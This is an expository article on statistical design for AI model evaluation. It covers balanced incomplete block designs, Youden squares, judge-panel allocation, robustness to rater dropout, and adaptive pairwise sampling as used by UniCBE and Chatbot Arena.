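Under an additive statistical model with uncorrelated noise of equal variance, comparing every pair with equal precision does not make the comparisons worse overall. Jack Kiefer's theorem shows that if a balanced incomplete block design exists for a given v, b and k, it is the best block design with those numbers by a wide range of criteria. *Optimal regular graph designs* (Cakiroglu, 2015) dates the result to 1975.

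Bailey and Cameron explain the three best-known criteria. A-optimality minimizes the average variance of the differences between models, which is usually what an evaluator cares about. D-optimality minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region for all the model effects. E-optimality minimizes the variance of the least precise contrast, where a contrast is any weighted comparison among the models. Kshirsagar proved that balanced designs are A-optimal, and Kiefer's theorem later extended this result to all three criteria and many others.

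ZIB's *Optimality of Block Designs*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof for plans in which no model appears twice in a block. Each plan has an information matrix, whose v − 1 nonzero eigenvalues measure how precisely the plan estimates v − 1 independent contrasts. These eigenvalues always sum to b(k − 1), however the evaluator arranges the blocks. The average variance of a difference is 2σ² times the average of their reciprocals, which for a fixed sum is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, as they are in a balanced plan. In the seven-model plan, the six eigenvalues sum to 14, so each is 7/3, and the average variance is 2σ² divided by 7/3, or 6σ²/7.

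The earlier plan with equal workloads but no balance (ABC, BCD and so on to GAB) uses the same number of judgments as the balanced plan, but its variances are unequal.

| Models compared | Raters shared | Variance in this plan | Variance in the balanced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.79σ² | 0.86σ² |
| A and C | 1 | 0.98σ² | 0.86σ² |
| A and D | 0 | 1.15σ² | 0.86σ² |
| Average of all pairs | 1 | 0.98σ² | 0.86σ² |

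The unbalanced plan would need about 14 percent more judgments to match the balanced plan's average precision, but it compares A and B more precisely. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a new model beats its predecessor should give that pair extra raters, which does not conflict with Kiefer's theorem.

The theorem also assumes a fixed block size. Pukelsheim and Sinha (1995), in *Optimal block designs revisited*, give an example in which dropping this condition allows a better design. With four treatments, comparing each of the six pairs twice takes 12 blocks and 24 observations. Replacing two of those blocks with one block of all four treatments leaves 11 blocks and the same number of observations. One eigenvalue rises from 4 to 5 and the other two stay at 4, so the new design is at least as good for every contrast and better for some. They prove that the balanced design remains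 optimal if no competing design has blocks larger than k, or if none has fewer blocks. The case for balance therefore depends on raters being unable to judge more than k outputs together. If some raters can judge more, the evaluator should consider giving them larger blocks.

The theorem also does not compare plans of different sizes. Bailey and Cameron note that an unbalanced plan with more blocks may give more information than a balanced one with fewer. The theorem does not directly cover votes analyzed with the Bradley–Terry model either, where a comparison between evenly matched models is more informative than a one-sided one.

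### Balancing position with Youden squares

A rater who reads three outputs in a row may favor the first. If model A always comes first, a plain balanced design cannot separate this advantage from A's quality. Randomizing the order removes the problem on average, but in a small study one model can still come first more often than the others. A Youden square prevents this by placing every model in each position equally often. The raters in the seven-model plan keep the same blocks but read the outputs within each block in this order.

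| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | D | F | B | E | G | C |
| Second | B | E | A | D | G | C | F |
| Third | C | A | G | F | B | D | E |

Each column is a block of the balanced design, and each row contains every model once. If all raters give the first output an extra point, every model gets that point once, so it cancels from the comparisons. The variance of each estimated difference is still 6σ²/7. Cheng (1981), in *Optimality and Construction of Pseudo-Youden Designs*, credits Kiefer with proving that a generalized form of this arrangement is optimal when both rows and columns affect the scores.

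A Youden square is usually a rectangle, despite its name. In the simplest case it is a Latin square with one row or column missing. A teaching example from the University of Southampton uses one to decide which three of four predator odors each of four mice is exposed to, and in what order.

Smith and Hartley proved that every balanced design with as many blocks as models can be ordered so that each model appears equally often in each position (cited in Jäger, Markström and colleagues, *Small Youden Rectangles, Near Youden Rectangles, and Their Connections*, 2019). *A Note on Incomplete Block Designs with Row Balance* (1953) extends the combination of position balance and equal precision to designs in which the number of blocks is a multiple of the number of models. The 12-block plan for nine models in blocks of three doesn't qualify, because nine models cannot each come first equally often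 in 12 blocks.

The condition b = v is restrictive. Leaving aside plans in which each rater skips just one model, Youden squares for up to 23 models are possible only with 7, 11, 13, 15, 16, 19, 21 or 23 models, and only for certain block sizes. Jäger and colleagues also list near-Youden rectangles, which still balance positions but allow some pairs of models to share one more block than others. A Youden square does not balance which output immediately precedes another, so a rater's reaction to the previous output can still distort the comparison.

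### UniCBE and even sampling

The arguments above assume that a model's advantage is the same on every item and against every opponent. Yuan, Feng and colleagues argue for even allocation without that assumption in *UNICBE* (2025). Each pairwise comparison they consider involves two models and one item. Some comparisons overstate a model's strength, because the item suits it or it happens to beat that opponent, and others understate it. These deviations would sum to zero if the evaluator made every possible comparison, since the full set defines the model's correct score.

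With a smaller budget, the evaluator wants the deviations in the sample to cancel as nearly as possible, but doesn't know which are large. If the sample includes the first comparison c₁ times, the second c₂ times and so on, the expected squared error grows with c₁² + c₂² + …. For a fixed number of comparisons, this sum is smallest when the counts are as equal as possible. The proof treats the deviations as independent. They aren't quite, because they must sum to zero, but correcting for this doesn't change the conclusion. The proof also assumes that the evaluator can't predict which comparisons will be informative, and an evaluator who can has a reason to sample unevenly.

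To check that the deviations are real, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair of 20 models on all 805 items of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of written instructions. They scaled the scores to average 1. A model's score on a single item differed from its overall score by more than 0.25 on average, while its score against a single opponent differed by only about 0.05. This suggests that an even spread over items matters more than an even spread over opponents. But part of the gap is noise, because a model's score on one item is based on 19 comparisons, while its score against one opponent is based on 805.

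They also examined 1.7 million votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. After dropping pairs with fewer than 50 comparisons, they found 81 triplets in which A usually beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow such cycles. Some of the 81 may be due to chance, since a win rate based on 50 votes has a standard error of about seven percentage points. But if any are real, a model's score depends on its opponents. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that rankings based on a single baseline model can then change with the choice of baseline, and it compares all pairs instead. If every pair is compared equally often, each score at least has a clear meaning, which is the model's average performance against the others in the study.

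UniCBE chooses comparisons one at a time by multiplying three weights:

- The first weight halves for every time the two models have already met, and for every time either has already been judged on that item.
- The second weight is larger for pairs whose win rate is still uncertain.
- The third weight is larger for models with few comparisons so far, including newcomers.

UniCBE then picks the comparison with the highest product. Because its second weight favors uncertain pairs, UniCBE is not purely a balancing method. Chatbot Arena's sampling rule also favors uncertain pairs.

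Yuan and colleagues tested UniCBE in 10,000 simulations, each with 15 of the 20 models and up to 8,000 of the 84,525 possible comparisons. UniCBE needed over 17 percent fewer comparisons than random sampling to estimate win rates with an average error close to 0.01. Random sampling spreads comparisons evenly only on average, so 8,000 random comparisons would miss about a quarter of the combinations of model and item. UniCBE's saving was over 30 percent when the judge ranked three models at a time, and over 50 percent when the simulation began with 11 models and added another after every 2,000 comparisons. UniCBE temporarily samples each new model more often so that its total catches up with the others.

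The best evidence for balance is that, when UniCBE's weights were removed one at a time, accuracy fell most without the first, which evens out pairs and items. But the simulations measured accuracy against GPT-4o's complete set of judgments, so the savings show how quickly a method reproduces GPT-4o's opinion, which may be wrong. UniCBE also did better than the alternatives with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, though the results fluctuated more. The alternatives were random sampling, Chatbot Arena's rule and AlpacaEval's fixed opponent. They did not include a balanced plan drawn up in advance, so it is unclear how much UniCBE would improve on one.

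### CyclicJudge and the panel's average

An evaluator can also balance the judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that LLM judges take turns, so that each scores the same number of a model's answers. This controls how often each judge scores each model but not how often two models share a block, so it is not a balanced incomplete block design. It resembles the rotation that made raw averages fair in the seven-model example.

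Zhu and colleagues compare three ways to use B judge calls on each of n items, given a panel of J judges. Their formulas divide the variance of a model's average score into three parts. G comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, S comes from differences in the judges' severity, and R is whatever remains.

| Allocation | Variance of the model's score |
|---|---|
| All J judges score each answer | (J·G + R) / (nB) |
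| A randomly chosen judge scores each answer | (G + S + R) / (nB) |
| The judges take turns | (G + R) / (nB) |

Using all the judges cancels the differences in their severity, but the budget then covers fewer answers. Assigning judges at random allows more answers, but the differences in severity add noise. Having the judges take turns avoids both problems, so the variance is never higher than with the other two methods.

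In the experiment, three models each answered 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and five judges scored every answer, producing 12,000 scores. When a single judge scored everything, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance. With five judge calls per item, having the judges take turns reduced the variance by about 30 to 35 percent compared with assigning them at random.

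That figure leaves out the variance due to the choice of questions, which no assignment of judges can reduce. If the evaluator wants to generalize from the 80 questions to a larger pool, Zhu and colleagues' estimates imply a reduction of only 8 or 9 percent. Their formulas also describe one model's score, not the difference between two. If the same judge scores every model on an item, uniform severity cancels from the differences even when the evaluator picks judges at random. Having judges take turns then helps only because judges are harsher on some models than on others. This rater-by-model interaction was large in the data, where one judge's bias could differ by about 1.7 points between models on a ten-point scale.

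Taking turns eliminates judge bias, as Zhu and colleagues say, but only under their definition of bias. Their statistical model requires the judges' biases to sum to zero, so a judge's bias is its distance from the panel's average, and a model's "true ability" is the average score the panel would give it. If all five judges give long answers an extra point, every bias is still zero, and the extra point counts as ability.

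The scores show how much depends on the panel. The judge Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02, more than it gave Llama 3.3 70B (7.87) or GPT-5.2 (7.91), although the full panel ranked Qwen last. Taking turns reduces the weight of this favoritism to a fifth but does not remove it. Llama leads Qwen by 0.74 points on the panel's average and would lead by about 0.96 without the Qwen judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that judges favored models from their own family in all four families it tested, so a panel's composition can systematically help some models.

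Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families assessed whether one sentence follows from another. They supplied about as much information as two independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that choosing judges from different families isn't enough, because their errors remained correlated when they shared a prompt. An evaluator can detect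 shared errors only by comparing the judges with something outside the panel, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples.

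## The case for approximate balance

People who favor approximate balance can accept Kiefer's theorem and still think exact balance is rarely worthwhile. In their view, equal workloads and a connected plan give most of the benefit. Once those are in place, making every pair of models appear together equally often improves the estimates only slightly, and it can multiply the number of raters.

A balanced plan for 36 models in 42 blocks of six does not exist, but if it did, its efficiency factor would be 0.857. No plan for 36 models with equal workloads and blocks of six can have a higher average efficiency. *Substitutes for the non-existent square lattice designs for 36 varieties* (2019) gives approximate plans for 36 treatments. One has five replicates, each a set of six blocks that covers every treatment once. If an experimenter loses a whole replicate, the remaining 24 blocks are too few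 for any balanced design with 36 treatments, but the average efficiency is still at least 0.834, within 3 percent of the limit.

### Judging 200 posters

*Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions* (Niu and Rosenberger, 2018) describes a competition where exact balance could not be achieved in practice. Every year, more than 200 students at Pennsylvania State University enter posters, and about 100 judges score five posters each. With 201 posters, even the smallest balanced design would need 2,010 judges, with 50 scoring each poster. The organizers also don't know how many judges they will have until the day of the competition, because some who signed up don't come and others arrive unannounced.

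Niu and Rosenberger's solution is to write the assignments one at a time, in an order that leaves a usable plan wherever it stops.

1. The first judge gets five posters at random.
2. Each of the next judges gets one poster that an earlier judge already has, which links the new block to the old ones. The other four come from the posters with the fewest reviews so far. With 200 posters, 50 judges are enough to link them all.
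3. Every later judge gets five of the posters with the fewest reviews.

This algorithm, called NB2, balances only the workloads. A stricter version, NB1, also redraws the latest assignment if it would make two posters share a second judge, and it starts over after about 500 failed attempts. The first 50 assignments go to faculty members, so that every poster has at least one faculty judge. The organizers hand out the assignments in order, which protects the plan against judges who never arrive, but not against a judge who takes an early assignment and fails to return it.

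Niu and Rosenberger simulated 1,000 competitions with 200 posters, 100 judges and 30 awards. They used past results to set the standard deviations at 7 points for poster quality, 6 for judge severity and 7 for noise. They compared both algorithms with a random assignment that guaranteed each poster only one review.

Under all three plans, the median competition gave awards to 18 of the 30 best posters. Compared run by run, the near-balanced plans typically got about one more award right than random assignment. They also did better in unlucky runs, where correct awards fell to 15 with NB1, 14 with NB2 and 13 with random assignment. Random assignment produced 27 disconnected plans, and Niu and Rosenberger could estimate scores for those only because their model treated the judges as a random sample from one population.

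Balancing pairs as well as workloads made no detectable difference to the awards or to three other measures of accuracy, so Niu and Rosenberger recommend the simpler NB2.

This finding may not carry over to a dozen models with many judgments each. The 100 poster judges covered 1,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs. If the pairings had fallen at random, only about 25 would have been repeats, so the pair check had almost nothing to correct. With 12 models and 33 raters who read four each, a balanced plan gives every pair of models three shared raters, whereas a random plan would leave about three of the 66 pairs with none and give a few pairs six or more. This unevenness matters more on a leaderboard, where readers compare particular models, than in a competition that picks 30 winners from 200. Niu and Rosenberger thought that NB1 might do slightly better when posters, judges and noise all vary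 less.

When there are many items, drawing a new random plan for each one also reduces imbalance. With seven models, seven blocks of three per item and 100 items, each pair would meet about 100 times, give or take nine. If each rater's work on each item is a separate block, the loss of average precision is well under 1 percent. Reusing one unbalanced plan for all 100 items would preserve its full loss, which was about 14 percent for the seven-model plan ABC, BCD and so on to GAB.

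### Fifty-five candidates in eleven blocks

Dedov (2025) reached a similar result with documents using JointRank, a method for ranking a long list of search results with an LLM. It divides the list into overlapping blocks, has the LLM rank each block separately, and merges the rankings. In one test, Dedov put 55 candidates into 11 blocks of ten, enough for each to appear twice. Dedov scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the top ten are correct and in the right order.

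| Plan | How it forms the blocks | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular | Any two blocks share exactly one candidate | 0.87 |
| Equal workloads | Shuffles the list twice and cuts it into tens | 0.86 |
| Sliding window | Takes overlapping runs of neighbors | 0.81 |
| Random | Draws each block independently | 0.74 |

Going from random blocks to equal workloads raised the score by 0.12, and arranging the pairs more evenly added only 0.01. Random blocks do badly mainly because some candidates appear in few or no blocks. On average, about six of the 55 would appear in none.

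The warning against leaving workloads to chance applies to AI models as well as documents, because the arithmetic of which items appear together is the same. The sizes of the gaps do not carry over, because Dedov's scores come from a simulated ranker that never makes a mistake, whereas raters of AI models are noisy. Each model would also normally appear in far more than two blocks, and random workloads even out as blocks accumulate. Dedov did not compare different plans with the same block size when testing real LLM rankers, but the results do support keeping blocks small. GPT-4.1 mini scored 57.7 out of 100 when it ranked 1,000 documents at once and 70.9 when it ranked overlapping blocks of 100.

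The Bradley–Terry model scored only 0.10 in the 55-candidate test. With an error-free ranker, the best candidate never loses, so its estimated strength grows without limit, and the estimates for lower-ranked candidates have similar problems. Bradley–Terry estimates need enough upsets that a chain of wins leads from any model to any other. Noisy judgments usually produce enough upsets, but a model that wins every comparison would cause the same problem.

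### Partially balanced designs

The triangular plan is a partially balanced design, which sorts pairs of models into a few classes so that all pairs in a class share the same number of blocks. Within each class, every model has the same number of partners. For every pair in a given class, the same number of other models must also fall in any chosen class with the first model and any chosen class with the second. In the triangular plan, each candidate shares one block with 18 others and none with the remaining 36. Another partially balanced plan puts 100 candidates in a ten-by-ten grid and uses the rows and columns as 20 blocks.

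The simplest kind is group-divisible. The evaluator divides the models into groups of equal size, and the number of blocks two models share depends only on whether they are in the same group. Bailey and Cameron report a theorem of Cheng's that a plan with two groups is optimal for its size by all the usual criteria if two models from different groups always share exactly one more block than two models from the same group.

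One such plan compares each of ten models with each of ten others. It takes 100 comparisons, whereas the balanced plan, which compares every pair of the 20 models, takes 190. If raters give numerical scores, the variance of an estimated difference is 0.38σ² for two models that were compared directly and 0.40σ² for two that were not. Per comparison, the plan is about 98 percent as efficient as the balanced one. Leaving out the direct comparison between two models can therefore lose very little precision, provided that they have many opponents in common.

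The classes in a partially balanced design need not correspond to natural groups, so an evaluator can assign models to them at random. Niu and Rosenberger rejected these designs because posters do not fall into natural classes, but the unknown number of judges was the more serious obstacle.

Nearly equal pair counts do not guarantee a good plan. With eight models and 12 pairwise comparisons, an evaluator can give every model three comparisons, repeat no pair, and still produce two clusters of four models joined by only two comparisons. Among the plans with equal workloads, Bailey and Cameron rank this one eighth by average precision. In the second-best plan, the models are the corners of a cube and the comparisons are its edges. The two-cluster plan would need about a quarter more judgments to match the cube plan.

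Even equal workloads are not always best. Linking 20 models takes at least 19 pairwise comparisons, and the best use of exactly 19 is to compare one model with each of the others. Any two of the others are then two steps apart, whereas models in a chain can be up to 19 steps apart. Bailey and Cameron cite unfinished work by Robert Johnson and Mark Walters suggesting that, with at least four times as many comparisons as models, nearly equal workloads are best and random plans that have them are very likely to be close to optimal.

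### Best–worst scaling

In best–worst scaling, an annotator sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown.

Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, used this method to score 7,097 tweets for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. For each emotion, they drew random sets of four tweets, making twice as many sets as there were tweets. Each tweet appeared in eight sets, and no two tweets appeared together more than once. The 1,701 anger tweets required 3,402 sets, whereas putting every pair of them together once would require at least 240,975.

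Three annotators judged each set. A tweet's score was the percentage of times annotators chose it as most intense minus the percentage of times they chose it as least intense. This score doesn't adjust for the other tweets in the set, so it relies on random assignment to make the tweets each one is compared with similar on average. To test the score's reliability, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez randomly split the annotations in half and scored the tweets from each half. The scores from the two halves correlated at 0.80 for anger and between 0.85 and 0.88 for the other emotions.

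*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) tested whether using more distinct sets improves reliability. Annotators judged 3,207 words and phrases for positive or negative sentiment. For a given total number of annotations, reliability was very similar with 1, 1.5 or 2 times as many sets as terms. Asking more people about the same sets worked about as well as adding sets with new pairs, which supports the view that pair coverage matters little once workloads are equal.

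Best–worst scaling was also more reliable than a nine-point rating scale, with a split-half correlation of 0.98 against 0.95. It reached 0.95 with 30 percent as many annotations. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a judgment on four terms as one annotation, so reaching 0.95 took an average of 12 readings per term, compared with ten under the rating scale. Reading a single word takes almost no time, but reading is most of the work of rating an essay, so best–worst scaling may not save any work on long outputs.

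### Building a plan by integer programming

A computer can search for a design when the numbers make one hard to find. In *Calculating balanced incomplete block design for educational assessment*, van der Linden and Carlson (1999) showed how to do this with 0-1 linear programming, where every unknown is 0 or 1 and every rule is a linear equation or inequality. Their blocks are test booklets, and groups of questions take the place of the models. They demonstrated the method on questions from a 1996 American mathematics assessment.

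For AI evaluation, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if rater j reads model i and 0 otherwise. Adding up the x's gives the workloads. Pair counts are harder because they involve products of two unknowns, which are not linear. The usual solution is to add another unknown, y, for each pair of models i and h and each rater j:

y ≤ xᵢⱼ, y ≤ xₕⱼ, y ≥ xᵢⱼ + xₕⱼ − 1

These inequalities make y equal to 1 exactly when rater j reads both models. Adding up the y's for a pair of models gives the number of raters who read both. The evaluator can require this number to be λ for every pair or, if no such plan exists, minimize its spread across pairs. With 20 models and 20 raters, there are 400 x's and 3,800 y's.

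The main advantage is that practical rules are easy to add. By setting the relevant x's to zero, an evaluator can keep an LLM judge from scoring models in its own family, or avoid assigning a rater text in a language they don't know. Exact balance may then be impossible, but the program can still find the most balanced plan that satisfies the rules.

### Keeping some pairs apart

Sometimes an evaluator wants certain pairs never to appear in the same block. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals by six language models with papers that researchers published in 2026. Reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Half of these documents formed 48 pairs, each made up of a proposal and a paper with overlapping ideas.

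Zhong and colleagues divided the 192 documents into six blocks of 32 and put the two members of every matched pair in different blocks. A reviewer who saw both might have ranked them against each other instead of rating each on its merits. Eleven reviewers completed 12 block reviews, so each document received two reviews.

A balanced design cannot keep chosen pairs apart, since every pair must appear together λ times. If a pair is separated, different reviewers read the two documents, and reviewer severity no longer cancels when they are compared. If severity has variance s² and noise has variance σ², the difference between the mean scores of two matched documents with two reviews each has variance σ² + s², compared with σ² if the same two reviewers had read both. Zhong and colleagues included a random effect for each reviewer to allow for this.

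The plan would be poor for ranking individual documents because no document appears in two blocks and, with 12 block reviews among 11 people, only one reviewer can link any blocks. But the study's main question was how proposals compare with papers on average. If each block contains a similar mix of the two, differences in reviewer severity largely cancel out of that comparison.

### When raters drop out

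Evaluators often lose raters after the work has begun. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) asked language-teaching practitioners to rate the tasks in a new benchmark. They excluded 20 raters who appeared to have cheated or given the same answer throughout. That left 221 raters and 1,447 ratings of 474 tasks, about three per task. Stable differences in how severely raters scored accounted for 27 to 33 percent of the variance in the ratings, so with so few ratings per task, losing one lenient rater could noticeably change a task's average.

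When a rater leaves a balanced plan, λ falls by one for every pair in that rater's block and stays the same for all other pairs. If rater 1, who reads A, B and C, leaves the seven-model plan, the variances change as follows.

| Models compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two of A, B and C | 0.86σ² | 1.50σ² |
| One of A, B and C with one of D to G | 0.86σ² | 1.07σ² |
| Two of D to G | 0.86σ² | 0.86σ² |
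| Average of all pairs | 0.86σ² | 1.07σ² |

Losing a rater raises the average variance by 25 percent in the balanced plan and by 26 percent, from 0.98σ² to 1.23σ², in the unbalanced plan with equal workloads. Approximate plans therefore lose about as much precision as balanced ones when a rater leaves. Their advantage is that the evaluator can start with however many raters are available and replace one without restoring an exact pattern.

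Missing data destroys balance more easily than connectedness. *Investigation into The Robustness of Balanced Incomplete Block Designs* (Godolphin and Warren, 2021) cites Ghosh's 1982 proof that a balanced plan stays connected after losing any r − 1 blocks, or any r − 1 individual judgments. No plan can guarantee more, because losing all r blocks that contain a model removes that model. The seven-model plan can therefore lose any two raters and stay connected. Some group-divisible plans are equally robust to lost blocks.

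Equal workloads alone do not provide this protection. Godolphin and Warren give a plan for seven treatments in seven blocks of three, with each treatment appearing three times. Losing just two judgments can split this plan into two parts, which makes 12 of the 21 comparisons impossible. Only two blocks connect the two parts, the same weakness as in the two clusters of four models.

*Comparing robustness properties of optimal designs under standard and compound criteria* (2017) describes two ways to measure this danger. The breakdown number is the smallest number of missing observations that makes the effect of interest impossible to estimate. The probability of breakdown is the chance that the effect becomes impossible to estimate when each observation has a given chance of going missing. An evaluator can estimate this probability by repeatedly deleting observations at random and counting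 how often the effect can't be estimated.

With seven raters, one can check every combination of dropouts. If each rater has a 10 percent chance of leaving, the balanced plan and the unbalanced plan from ABC to GAB have the same chance, about 0.7 percent, of losing at least one comparison entirely. Godolphin and Warren's weaker plan has more than twice that risk, even though its workloads are also equal. For larger plans, *A Link Between the E-Value and the Robustness of Block Designs* (Godolphin, 2016) gives simple bounds on how many blocks or observations a plan can lose and still be sure to stay connected.

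Balanced plans with the same parameters can also differ slightly in their robustness to lost observations. Godolphin and Warren compared the four distinct plans for eight treatments in 14 blocks of four. In the most robust plan, no two blocks share three treatments. After the worst possible loss of five of the 56 observations, that plan's efficiency fell to 72.1 percent of the original, compared with 71.6 percent for the others.

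A larger study can protect its balance by giving each rater a balanced set of blocks. The plan for 20 models, five raters and 95 items does this, and each pair of models shares 15 blocks in total. If one rater withdraws before starting, every pair still shares 12 blocks, so the plan remains balanced. Each item will lack scores for four models, but every model will miss the same number of items. A rater who stops partway upsets the balance, though the other four raters' complete sets keep the plan connected.

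## The case for spending more comparisons where they are most informative

People who favor adaptive allocation think that equal numbers of comparisons are the wrong goal. If one model beats another 19 times in 20, the evaluator learns little from comparing them again and could use those judgments on two models that nobody can yet tell apart. Kiefer's theorem does not count against this view, because it does not directly cover win-loss outcomes.

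### Information per comparison

Let d be the first model's log-strength minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first wins with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the log-likelihood of one result is yd − log(1 + e^d). Its first derivative with respect to d is y − p, and its second is −p(1 − p). A more sharply curved log-likelihood gives a more precise estimate of d, so p(1 − p) measures the information in one comparison. After n direct comparisons, the estimate of d has variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)).

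An even match gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. A match that one side wins 95 percent of the time gives 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so it takes more than five times as many comparisons to reach the same precision. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, note that when a benchmark compares every candidate with one baseline model, a baseline that is much too strong or too weak produces nearly one-sided results that hardly distinguish the candidates.

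Suppose three models, A, B and C, have strengths of 57, 38 and 2, and the evaluator can run 300 comparisons. The table gives the standard error of each estimated gap when every pair gets 100 comparisons, and when the pair A and B gets 200 and the other two pairs get 50 each. Both columns include the indirect evidence from comparisons with the third model.

| Models compared | Stronger model wins | Gap in log-strength | Standard error, equal counts | Standard error, 200/50/50 |
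|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| B and C | 95% | 2.94 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 97% | 3.35 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Equal counts do not give equal precision here, and they often fail to settle the only open question, whether A is better than B. The evaluator would detect A's lead at the 5 percent significance level about 54 percent of the time with equal counts and 81 percent of the time with the uneven plan. Under the uneven plan, C would still trail B by almost six standard errors.

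Aiming for equal precision would be even worse. It would take about 22 comparisons of A with B, 113 of B with C and 164 of A with C. Every standard error would then be 0.35, only slightly smaller than the gap between A and B.

The D-optimal plan, which gives the smallest joint confidence region, compares A with B 150 times and B with C 150 times, but never compares A with C. If the three models were equally strong, the balanced plan would be D-optimal. The best plan therefore depends on the strengths the evaluator is trying to measure, so this approach has to estimate them along the way.

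Recent work does the same without relying on the Bradley–Terry model. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive rules for collecting judgments that make the confidence intervals as narrow as a budget allows. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tested a method for choosing comparisons on Chatbot Arena data, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 LLM judgments. The method gave the best average results, but for a given number of human labels, its advantage shrank as the number of LLM judgments increased.

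### How many judgments a close pair needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, puts the standard sample-size formula in a convenient form. Let δ be the better model's win rate minus one half, leaving out ties. An evaluator who tests at the 5 percent level and wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference needs about

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

judgments. Lee's example is a pair in which one model wins 56 percent of a 50-vote pilot. The margin is 0.06, so the evaluator needs about 731 judgments, while Lee puts a typical budget for one pair on Chatbot Arena at 500 or fewer. The figure of 731 is itself shaky, because a win rate based on 50 votes has a standard error of seven percentage points, more than the six-point margin.

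Lee examined 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. Six of them, or 17.6 percent, had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 judgments to detect. Over all 34 pairs the median was 0.32, which takes only 26. These pairs are few and not a random sample, but they illustrate how giving every pair 200 judgments would provide far more than the typical pair needs and too few for the close ones. Lee adds that when a study finds no difference, the reason is often too few judgments, not equally good models.

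Close pairs are thus both the most informative per comparison and the hardest to settle. Each comparison provides information of at most 0.25, but the precision required grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Detecting a one-point margin would take about 26,000 judgments. An evaluator who always picks the most uncertain pair can therefore use the whole budget on a near-tie of no practical importance, unless the plan sets a smallest margin worth detecting.

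### When only the top models matter

In active ranking, the statisticians' term for searching adaptively for an order, the number of judgments needed depends heavily on how much of the order the evaluator wants. Suppose 20 models are ranked so that each beats the next one down 55 percent of the time. By Lee's formula, separating two neighbors takes about 1,052 judgments, so establishing the full order by directly comparing all 19 neighboring pairs takes about 20,000.

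To find the top three models, in any order, the evaluator only needs to know whether each model ranks above or below the cutoff between third and fourth place. Separating the third and fourth models still takes 1,052 judgments. But the fifth model loses to the third 60 percent of the time, so separating those two takes about 268, and separating the twentieth from the third takes only a dozen. Comparing each of the top three with the fourth model, and each model below the fourth with the third, takes about 2,200 judgments, roughly a ninth of the number needed for the full order.

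This calculation slightly overstates the advantage of the adaptive approach because it assumes the evaluator already knows which models are near the line. Finding out takes a first round of comparisons among all 20, and a strong model that does badly by chance in that round may not be compared again. The adaptive approach also leaves less data for anyone who wants to choose between the twelfth and thirteenth models, perhaps because both are cheap to run.

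### Chatbot Arena's original sampling rule

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described a rule of this kind for choosing which two models a visitor to the site would compare. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The rule estimated how much one more vote would narrow each pair's confidence interval, and it selected pairs with probability proportional to that reduction:

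P(pair) ∝ √(Σ/n) − √(Σ/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and Σ is an estimate of how variable its results are. This rule is for estimating each pair's win rate, not the gap in log-strength. Even matches should get extra votes on that scale too, because their win rates are the noisiest. After 100 votes, the standard error is 5 percentage points for an even match and 2.2 points for a match where one model wins 95 percent of the time.

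The rule departs from balance less than one might expect. With Σ simplified to p(1 − p), it selects an even match 2.3 times as often as a match that one model wins 95 percent of the time, if both have the same number of votes. But the rule also favors pairs with fewer votes, so a pair with four times as many votes as an otherwise identical pair is selected only about an eighth as often. In the long run, the even match therefore gets only about 1.4 times as many votes as the 95 percent match.

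Chiang and colleagues tested the rule on votes simulated from strengths fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating the table of pairwise win rates to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random selection and 4,400 with the adaptive rule. Estimating the Bradley–Terry strengths to a set precision took 17,200 and 16,400 votes, a saving of under 5 percent. This smaller saving is the relevant one because the leaderboard ranks models by their strengths. The saving is likely smaller because each strength is estimated from votes against many opponents, so it depends less on any one pair. UniCBE, which also evens out pairs and items, did better than this rule in its developers' tests.

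### Correcting for uneven sampling

Choosing comparisons adaptively distorts simple win rates because models no longer face the same mix of opponents. In the three-model example, A wins 78 percent of its comparisons when it meets B and C equally often, but 67 percent under the uneven plan, where it meets B four times as often as C.

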